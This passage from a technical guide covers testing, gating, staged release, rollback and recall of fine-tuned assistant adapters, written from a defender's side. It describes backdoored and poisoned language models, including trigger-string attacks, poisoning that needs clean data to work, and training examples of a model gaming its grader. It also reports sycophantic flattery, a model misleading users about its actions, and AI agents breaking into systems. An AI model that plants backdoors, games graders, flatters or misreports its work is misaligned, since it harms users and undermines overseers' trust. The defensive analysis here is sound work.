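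The company could have another AI model grade the answers. Grzelak and colleagues consider this worth exploring but warn that an attacker might mislead the judge through the text of the answers. A judge can also make consistent errors, which a larger sample won't correct. Clarke and colleagues found that the AI judge in one of their backdoor experiments was too lenient. The company should have people grade a random part of the sample and see how often they disagree with the judge.

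### Why a test set wears out

Suppose all 200 adapters are equally good and answer exactly 90% of refund questions correctly. On a test of 500 questions, their scores will vary by luck. If their errors are independent, the best score will typically be between 93% and 94%. The team would report an improvement of almost four points that doesn't exist, and the winner would probably score about 90% on new questions. In practice, the adapters share a base model and make many of the same mistakes, which makes the effect smaller.

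Revising the adapters makes this worse. Each time an engineer changes the training data and keeps the change because the score rose, the adapter fits those particular test questions a little more closely. This happens even if nobody cheats or copies a test question into the training data. AI agents that run experiments day and night will make a test set unreliable sooner than engineers will, because they test more often.

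The estimate of 149,000 also assumes that engineers learn only whether each model passed. If the gate reported a score in whole percentage points, each result could have 101 values instead of two, and the estimate would rise to about 776,000 examples. Engineers would learn even more if they could read the model's wrong answers.

### Keeping a test set useful

Inside the sandbox, the team can use a development set as often as it likes and see full scores and every answer. The results will gradually overstate how good the models are, but the team only needs them to choose a candidate. The company keeps its release set outside the sandbox, where the engineers cannot reach it, and uses it only for nominated adapters. The scoring service counts every use of the release set.

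The most reliable fix for a worn-out test set is to replace it. The system that Renggli and colleagues built warns the team when a set has reached its limit. The team then collects new examples and can give the old ones to the engineers for development. The assistant gets new questions from customers every day, so most of the work is cleaning and grading them.

The company can also make a set last longer by giving engineers less feedback. At one extreme, only someone outside the team sees the results for the models they submit. This reduces the number of examples needed for 32 models to 55,000, but engineers can't learn from their failures.

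Renggli and colleagues describe a compromise that suits a release gate well. Engineers see every result, but they retire the test set as soon as a model passes. Every result before that is a fail, so only one sequence of results is possible at each step, and the team again needs only 55,000 examples for up to 32 attempts. It may have to replace the set after the first attempt, though, if that model passes. An assistant team whose candidates usually pass would need a new set almost every week.

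Comparing the new model with the old one can reduce the testing work much further. If the two give different results on no more than 10% of examples, their accuracies can't differ by more than 10 percentage points, and a tighter inequality applies. For 32 models fixed in advance, an error of one percentage point and a failure chance of one in 10,000, the number of examples needed falls from 267,385 to about 29,000. People also need to label only the examples on which the models disagree. With one new model a day, that comes to 2,188 labels.

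Renggli and colleagues designed this for models that choose from a fixed set of answers. Two adapters will rarely produce the same sentence, so the assistant team would have to compare decisions instead, such as whether each answer promises a refund. A program could extract most of these decisions and pass the disagreements to a person.

The researchers tried their system on eight successive models that a team had entered in a competition to recognise emotions in messages. The organisers had released 5,509 test examples after the competition ended. The basic method would have needed 44,268 examples for an error of two points, but successive models differed so little that 5,509 were enough when the developer received no feedback. With feedback, the error rose to 2.2 points. The developer would have preferred the last model, but under all three conditions the researchers tried, the system selected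 the one before it, in line with the results on the test examples. One small competition is limited evidence, but a separate release set should catch this kind of mistake.

All these calculations depend on future questions resembling the test questions. If the company starts selling concert tickets, a score based on questions about shoes is little help in predicting how well the adapter will handle ticket refunds. The company can't detect such a change with the release set, so it also has to test the adapter on live traffic (covered in the next section).

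### Ten thousand clean answers and one hidden trigger

A clean test result is useful evidence against accidental faults. Suppose adapter 143 answers 10,000 randomly chosen customer questions without making a false promise. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/10,000, so the company can be 95% confident that the adapter fails on no more than about 0.03% of similar questions.

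A backdoor could still be present, because an attacker doesn't draw questions at random. The attacker might have chosen one of the roughly 209 billion strings of eight lowercase letters as a trigger. Even if each of the 10,000 questions had contained a different one of these strings, the chance of including the trigger would have been about one in 21 million. The attacker knows the trigger and can type it on the first attempt. A million more clean answers would lower the estimated failure rate for ordinary customers but barely change the attacker's chances.

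Grzelak and colleagues make the same point about large models in general, that tests on sample inputs cannot rule out bad behaviour on a crafted one. For this reason, they consider red teaming, in which people deliberately attack their own company's system, more important. Red teams can try likely triggers, such as odd punctuation, dates, product codes and phrases from the training data. They may find a careless attacker's trigger but are very unlikely to guess a random string.

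### What a backdoor detector can add

A tool that examined the weights directly could in principle find a backdoor without knowing the trigger. ModelScan and PickleScan look only for hidden programs, so their miss rates don't cover backdoors in the weights. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static analysis, which examines files without running them, can't fully detect subtle backdoors, and they give no error rates for any detector. Booth and colleagues recommend scanning for backdoors but don't name a method. According to NCSC-NZ, it can be hard to verify how well AI security tools work, so users should assess a tool themselves before relying on it.

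The assistant company can do that quickly, because adapters take little time to train. It can plant backdoors in some of its own adapters, mix them with clean ones and count the detector's mistakes. It needs a fair number of backdoored adapters to estimate the miss rate well. If the detector catches all of 20 planted backdoors, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, by the same calculation as for the 10,000 answers. Catching all of 300 would lower that limit to 1%. Both figures apply only to backdoors like the planted ones, and an attacker with a copy of the detector could keep adjusting a backdoor until the detector missed it.

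False alarms matter less at the gate than they would inside the sandbox. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean adapters would raise about ten false alarms a week if the team ran it on all 200. It would raise two or three a year if the team ran it only on nominated adapters, so someone could investigate each one properly. The company should therefore treat an alarm as a reason for quarantine and give much less weight to a clean result.

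### Poisoned data that looks harmless on its own

Since tests of the finished adapter can miss a backdoor, the gate also has to consider the training data. Training a trial adapter on a supplier's new batch of conversations alone can fail to reveal a problem with that batch. Clarke and colleagues found that their poisoned examples created a backdoor only after clean examples were added.

Researchers told a teacher model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a student model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the student answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise. Training on the original 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no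 German, so the extra training time was not the cause.

With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the backdoor's success rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and, unexpectedly, fell to zero when all of them were. A company that tested a model tuned only on poisoned lists would have seen the backdoor at its weakest.

Clarke and colleagues describe the effect of this contrast with a simple statistical model. With poisoned lists alone, training tends to link German with the number task, because the task is a much larger part of each example than the name. The clean lists weaken that link. In the model, the share of the teacher's habit that the student shows when it sees the trigger is

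L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qk)),

where p is the number of poisoned examples, k is the number of clean ones, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists linking the habit with the task and with the trigger. Using the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and taking q as 1, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean ones raises it to 0.76. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness to the measured 72.0% is not evidence that the model is right. It also fails to explain why, in some of their experiments, a large enough number of poisoned examples worked without any clean data.

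Another of their experiments used 970 examples, which is closer to the size of the team's tuning data. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the test that would grade it, and came with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The rest came with an ordinary assistant's instruction. When 20% of the examples were poisoned, the student gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 15.7% of the time under the grading-script instruction, compared with 6.7% for a student trained only on poisoned examples. These are the highest rates each run reached, averaged over three runs. Under the ordinary instruction the rate was 4.5%, close to that of the untrained model, so a test that used only the product's normal instruction would have missed the problem.

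In the German experiment, the student needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones to acquire the backdoor. No backdoor formed when general instruction data replaced the clean lists, or when the names were removed from all the examples. The researchers used two small language models and data they had poisoned themselves, and did not test full tuning of larger models. Screening each example for harmful content is not enough, since Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

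The lesson for the assistant team is to test the adapter trained on the final mixture, and to approve the mixture as a whole instead of relying on separate approvals of its parts. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify the source of the data, such as a distinctive template, before mixing, though they haven't tested this. The team could replace every customer's name with a placeholder and put all its conversations in one format. It could also list any words or layouts that appear in only one supplier's batch and include them in the release tests. That would have exposed the Michael backdoor, but an attacker who chose a rarer feature might still go unnoticed.

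### Limits attached to an approval

Some backdoors will get past every test, so the gate should also limit what an approved adapter can do. The gate Tan and colleagues describe enforces minimal permissions, restricted network and file access, and central logging. The approval for adapter 143 might name one base model, one use (customer chat) and the limits on orders and refunds described earlier. The adapter has to go through the gate again before another team can use it with more access.

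The company can add a fixed filter around the model. Grzelak and colleagues point out that engineers can check such a filter separately with ordinary, repeatable tests. The assistant's filter might stop any message that contains a refund amount the order system hasn't confirmed. It would catch that false promise whether it came from mislabelled data or from a trigger, but it would miss a refund promise that doesn't state an amount.

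The registry entry for adapter 143 should record who approved it, the approved use, the test results that supported the decision and the known weaknesses. Booth and colleagues recommend keeping the reasons for choosing a model with each release. They also recommend tracking which models a company trained on sensitive data, so that it can decide whether to restrict access to them. They advise companies to document any parts of a model that the company's secure development practices don't cover. For this adapter, that includes the base model's original training data, which the company never saw.

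## Staged release, rollback and recall

Adapter 143 has passed the promotion gate, but customers will ask questions that the company didn't test. The company therefore releases it in steps and monitors its performance. If the adapter performs badly, a rollback restores the previous version in the product. A recall withdraws every copy of a bad model and everything built from it.

### From shadow running to full traffic

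In shadow running, the new model receives the same live requests as the current one. The system records the new model's answers but sends customers only the current model's. Engineers can then compare the two on real requests before any customer depends on the new model. Running every request through both models roughly doubles the computation, but a company can shadow only a sample of requests.

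A shadow copy must not act on its answers. If both adapters could pay refunds, some customers would get two, so the company has to connect the shadow copy to a simulated refund system. The shadow copy also reads real customer data, which a compromised model might leak, so its server needs the same limits on permissions and network access as the live copy's server.

Shadow running tests single answers better than it tests conversations. Suppose the current adapter apologises for a late parcel, while the new one would have asked for the order number. The customer replies to the apology, so nobody learns how the conversation would have gone with the new adapter.

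The company next sends a small share of real traffic, often 1%, to the new model and shows customers its answers. This step, called a canary release, reveals whether customers complain, rephrase their questions or give up. If nothing goes wrong, the company raises the share in steps, perhaps to 5%, 25% and then 100%. It should assign each customer to one model so that no conversation switches models halfway through.

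| Step | Customers exposed | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | None | Finds crashes, delays and changed answers | Can't show how customers react |
| First slice | A few | Shows reactions and large faults | Slow to reveal small faults |
| Gradual increase | A growing share | Shows smaller faults and problems under load | Misses faults that nobody measures |
| Rollback | None, once complete | Stops further harm in the product | Doesn't reach other copies or undo past harm |

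O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production*, which draws on Google engineers' experience, notes that rollback is very fast during a gradual release because the old model is still running. It also says teams should practise rollback, because many machine-learning outages in Google's large services came from new models that were worse than the old ones or in an incompatible format. After such outages, the teams wrote and rehearsed rollback procedures, and engineers could then deal with later bad releases within an hour.

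In one outage, new models relied on software features that older production programs lacked. The mismatch also slowed the rollback, and Google now encourages automatic compatibility checks before releases and rollbacks. The assistant company could have the same problem if last week's adapter needs last week's template or tokenizer. The company should roll back the whole signed bundle, then run a fixed set of questions with known good answers to confirm that the old version works.

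### Uber's safeguards

Uber built these steps into Michelangelo, the platform that runs its models. In October 2025, Uber reported that over 75% of its critical online uses had shadow tests and planned to reach 100% by the end of the year. Some uses get an automatic shadow test that mainly checks whether the new model's predictions have drifted from the old one's. Teams with more complicated needs can write their own checks and choose how much traffic to copy.

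A new version then starts with a small share of traffic. If its error rate, response time or processor use crosses a threshold, the platform automatically restores the last good version. These triggers can catch a model that crashes or slows down, but not one that promptly returns a wrong prediction, so Uber also monitors the predictions and their input data, and can block a promotion when those checks raise an alarm.

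Uber combines four measures into a readiness score:

- the share of production models that a team has evaluated on stored data in the last 30 days;
- the share of deployments that had a shadow test on live traffic;
- the share of the machine-learning code that automated tests cover;
- the share of production models with active performance monitoring and alerts.

By mid-2025, more than 75% of critical models had reached at least the "Intermediate" level. The score gives credit for having the safeguards, regardless of what they find, and Uber tracks accuracy and drift separately. Uber doesn't report how many incidents the system has prevented. The only result it describes is that faults which used to go unnoticed for days are now found within hours. That would be a large improvement, but Uber gives no figures to support it.

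### How long a small slice takes to reveal a fault

Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests a second, and the company needs 30 minutes to notice a fault and reverse the release. At full traffic, the faulty model answers

1,000 × 1,800 seconds = 1.8 million requests.

With a 1% slice, it answers 18,000. But a small slice also supplies evidence more slowly. Suppose the old model fails on 0.1% of requests and the new one on 0.2%. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power. It also accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models are equally good. The number of requests needed from each model is about

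n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Here, the formula gives

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001996) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500.

The 1% slice receives ten requests a second, so collecting 23,500 takes 39 minutes. The company can save time by comparing the slice with all the remaining traffic instead of with an equal number of requests. It then needs about 15,700 requests from the new model, which take 26 minutes to collect.

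With traffic split evenly between the models, the faulty model would receive 23,500 requests in only 47 seconds. The same number of customers would use it before there was enough evidence, so the 1% slice reduces exposure only afterwards, while somebody decides what to do. If that takes 30 minutes, the 1% slice exposes another 18,000 requests and the even split another 900,000. Automatic rollback shortens this delay, which makes a larger slice safer.

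The size of the fault matters even more:

| Failure rate rises from 0.1% to | Requests needed from each model | Time with a 1% slice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 160 | 16 seconds |
| 0.2% | About 23,500 | 39 minutes |
| 0.11% | About 1.65 million | 46 hours |

The formula is only approximate for numbers as low as 160, but a serious fault still shows up almost at once. So a company can start with a very small release for a few minutes to catch serious faults, then expand it for long enough to find smaller problems.

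Most companies have less traffic than this. If the assistant gives 20,000 answers a day, a 1% slice would take almost four months to collect 23,500 answers, and a 10% slice would take 12 days. Somebody also has to recognise the failures. A program can count crashes, but finding false refund promises requires grading answers, which is as slow here as it was at the gate. The assistant company will probably learn more from complaints and from reading answers where the two adapters disagree.

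A program that repeats the comparison every minute and rolls back at the first significant difference will raise false alarms much more than 5% of the time. It needs a stricter threshold or a test designed for repeated checks.

### The overly agreeable GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. One user said it had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

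OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. The company had tested several changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The results looked good both in the tests on stored questions and in the A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

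A longer A/B test would probably not have helped. The test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the training had also rewarded, so adding users would have made OpenAI more confident in a misleading result. Testing a model on a fraction of users can reveal a fault only if the company measures something that the fault makes worse.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

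OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the measurements looked good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and publish the known weaknesses of each update.

### Three faults that left Claude's weights unchanged

In August 2025, users complained that Claude, Anthropic's model, had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to faults in the systems that run the model rather than in its weights, so checking the weights' digests would have found nothing wrong.

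The longest-lasting fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread requests among servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others.

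The other two faults began in late August. A wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. Separately, engineers improved the program that chooses each next token and removed an older workaround they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a flaw in the chips' compiler that sometimes made the program miss the most probable token. The flaw appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

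Benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and canary groups all missed the faults. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its overall test scores hardly changed. The symptoms also differed between hardware platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic noticed the growing complaints but had no clear way to connect them with particular changes.

Average results hide this kind of fault. Suppose Claude had normally failed on 5% of requests, but on 10% of those sent to the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate would have risen from 5% to 5.04%. By the formula above, detecting that rise takes about 4.7 million requests from before the change and as many from after it. Comparing the two types of server directly takes about 430 requests from each. A company should therefore record which server, software version and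 settings produced each answer, and compare results by each of these. Uber's monitoring system can divide its results by region and by the program making the request.

Anthropic rolled back the wrong setting on 2 September and the token-selection change on 4 or 12 September, depending on the model. It fixed the routing on 4 September and had deployed the fix across its own platform by 16 September. It also developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, planned to run quality tests continuously on the live service, and began checking new releases for unexpected characters.

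### Releases in 2026

A similar failure followed the next spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's coding product in 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. On 26 March, it tried to reduce computation by clearing old reasoning once from conversations that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn as well, so Claude no longer had its reasoning for earlier choices. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude's coding worse.

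The reasoning mistake got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments had hidden it from the people testing it. The short-answer instruction passed weeks of internal testing, but one of a broader set of tests run after the release showed a 3% drop. Anthropic reversed or corrected all three changes by 20 April. It said it would test every change to the product's system prompt more widely, and add gradual releases and waiting periods for changes that might make Claude less capable.

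The assistant company should also stage changes to its prompt, template or reasoning settings, even when the adapter stays the same, because an ordinary code review may not reveal how such changes affect the model's behaviour.

OpenAI made a different decision in September 2026, when it called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. The model wrote better than its predecessor, but it sometimes misled users about what it had done or carried on with a task when it should have checked first. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to block releases over behaviour like this.

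Companies sometimes knowingly make a model worse in one way to improve it in another. On 29 October, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for free ChatGPT users, to make it flatter less and write more briefly. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. OpenAI published these results with the update. A rule that automatically reversed any update that caused a decline would have reversed this one, so a company has to decide beforehand which losses it will accept.

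### Why a rollback may leave the problem in place

A rollback changes the version a product uses, but the bad model may remain in another product or on an engineer's laptop, or may have influenced later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example. After the release of GPT-5.1 in late 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers because training for an optional "Nerdy" personality had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

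OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and the model then in use mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 mentioned both creatures more than its predecessor did, although it had never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product to suppress the habit.

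Withdrawing the personality worked like a rollback. A recall would also have required finding the affected data and every model already training on it. People noticed the goblins because the word is odd and easy to see. A preference for one courier over another could have spread the same way for much longer before anyone noticed.

### Recalling a compromised base model

Suppose the assistant team has used its base model for 12 weeks when the publisher announces that an attacker poisoned the training data. The publisher doesn't know the trigger. In those weeks, the team has trained 2,400 adapters and released 12 of them, and all 2,400 depend on the compromised weights.

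The product is the most urgent problem. Restoring last week's adapter would not help, because it uses the same base model. The company can pass customers to its staff or, if it has already tested one, switch to a spare assistant built on another developer's model. It must also turn off automatic rollback, which might otherwise restore one of the 12 compromised releases as the last good version.

The company then searches its provenance records for every artefact that lists the base model's digest among its inputs. It repeats the search for each result until nothing new appears. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend tracking dependencies for exactly this purpose. The search might produce this list:

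| Found in the records | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The original download and the converted safetensors file | Blocks both and keeps one copy in quarantine as evidence |
| 2,400 adapters, including 12 releases | Cancels every approval and deletes the weights, but keeps the records |
| Merged and compressed versions | Blocks and deletes them |
| 20,000 practice conversations that one adapter wrote | Stops further use until somebody has assessed them |
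| Another team's model, trained on those conversations | Tells its owners, who restrict it and decide whether to retrain |

Searching storage for the base model's digest would find exact copies, even renamed ones. It would miss the compressed and merged versions, which have different digests, so the company needs the lineage records to find those. Neither method covers copies on laptops that are switched off or copies sent to customers, so the company has to ask the laptop users and customers to delete them.

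Next, the company blocks the digests in the internal mirror, the model registry and the production servers. Blocking alone is weak, because a slightly altered copy has a new digest. If the production servers already accept only approved digests, cancelling the approval is enough. Either way, a server that checks a model only when loading it will keep using the copy in memory until somebody restarts the server. A recalled model may also still be loaded on servers where it no longer receives traffic. Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* describes many older models in this state and the automatic process Uber built to retire them.

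The company also has to decide which credentials to replace. If the attacker changed only the weights, and the assistant could neither read credentials nor run commands, there may be none to replace. If the download also contained hidden code, every job that opened it could have sent the attacker any credentials the job could read. The company should then rebuild the affected machines before replacing all of those credentials, because an intruder still on the machines could steal the new ones.

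Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a real response of this kind. In July 2026, a malicious dataset ran code on one of the site's data-processing machines, and the intruder, a system of AI agents, collected credentials and moved into several internal systems. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. It then confirmed that its container images and published software were clean, and found no evidence that anyone had altered the public models. Digital Trends later reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

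During the investigation, Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI services to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but they rejected the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It instead ran an open-weight model on its own machines and completed the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. A company that plans to investigate incidents this way should choose and test such a model in advance, and make sure it isn't built on the same base model as the one under investigation.

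Finally, the assistant team has to replace the adapters it withdrew. With ordinary software, developers fix the faulty component and then update each program that depends on it, as Chaudhuri and colleagues describe. The team can't move its old adapters to a new base model, so it trains new ones and puts the best through the gate and the staged release. It can reuse conversations that people wrote. It doesn't need to replace the 2,388 adapters it never released.

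O'Reilly's guide calls any rollback process that teams don't regularly exercise "essentially broken". Recalls are rarer than rollbacks, so the company could practice them every few months by picking an old dataset or base model, asking an engineer to list everything derived from it, and timing the search. If an adapter were missing from the list, the company would find the gap in its records before an emergency.

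### A backdoor that no live metric reveals

Now suppose the base model contains a backdoor that nobody has announced. It makes the assistant approve a refund whenever a message includes a certain string of eight letters. Ordinary customers never type the string, so adapter 143 behaves normally in shadow running, in the 1% slice and at full traffic. A month later, the attacker starts using it ten times a day.

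On a service with 1,000 requests a second, that is about one request in 8.6 million. If the normal failure rate is 0.1%, detecting the increase would take more than a trillion requests by the formula, or about 37 years of full traffic, so extending the staged release from a week to a month would make no practical difference. The extra refunds may not even count as failures, because the system paid them without an error.

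An alarm triggered by a single forbidden action has a better chance of catching an attack than one that depends on a change in the average. The company could check every refund against the order system and investigate the first one without a matching return. This works if the attack breaks a written rule, but an attacker who places real orders and claims plausible refunds might not break any.

An accountant, another company or a researcher who finds the trigger may discover the attack. If the company has kept its conversation logs, a program can search them for the trigger and list every time the attacker used it. Investigators who don't know the trigger can only look for suspicious refunds. Keeping the logs for months puts users' privacy at risk, so the company should store them separately and let few people read them.

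Suppose the assistant can pay up to $20 without a person's approval. Ten false $20 refunds a day for six months come to about $36,000. Once somebody discovers the backdoor, completing the recall in one day instead of 30 prevents $5,800 in further losses but doesn't recover the earlier ones. A daily limit of $50 on automatic refunds to any one account would reduce those earlier losses if the attacker had only a few accounts, and the company can set that limit before it knows about the backdoor.
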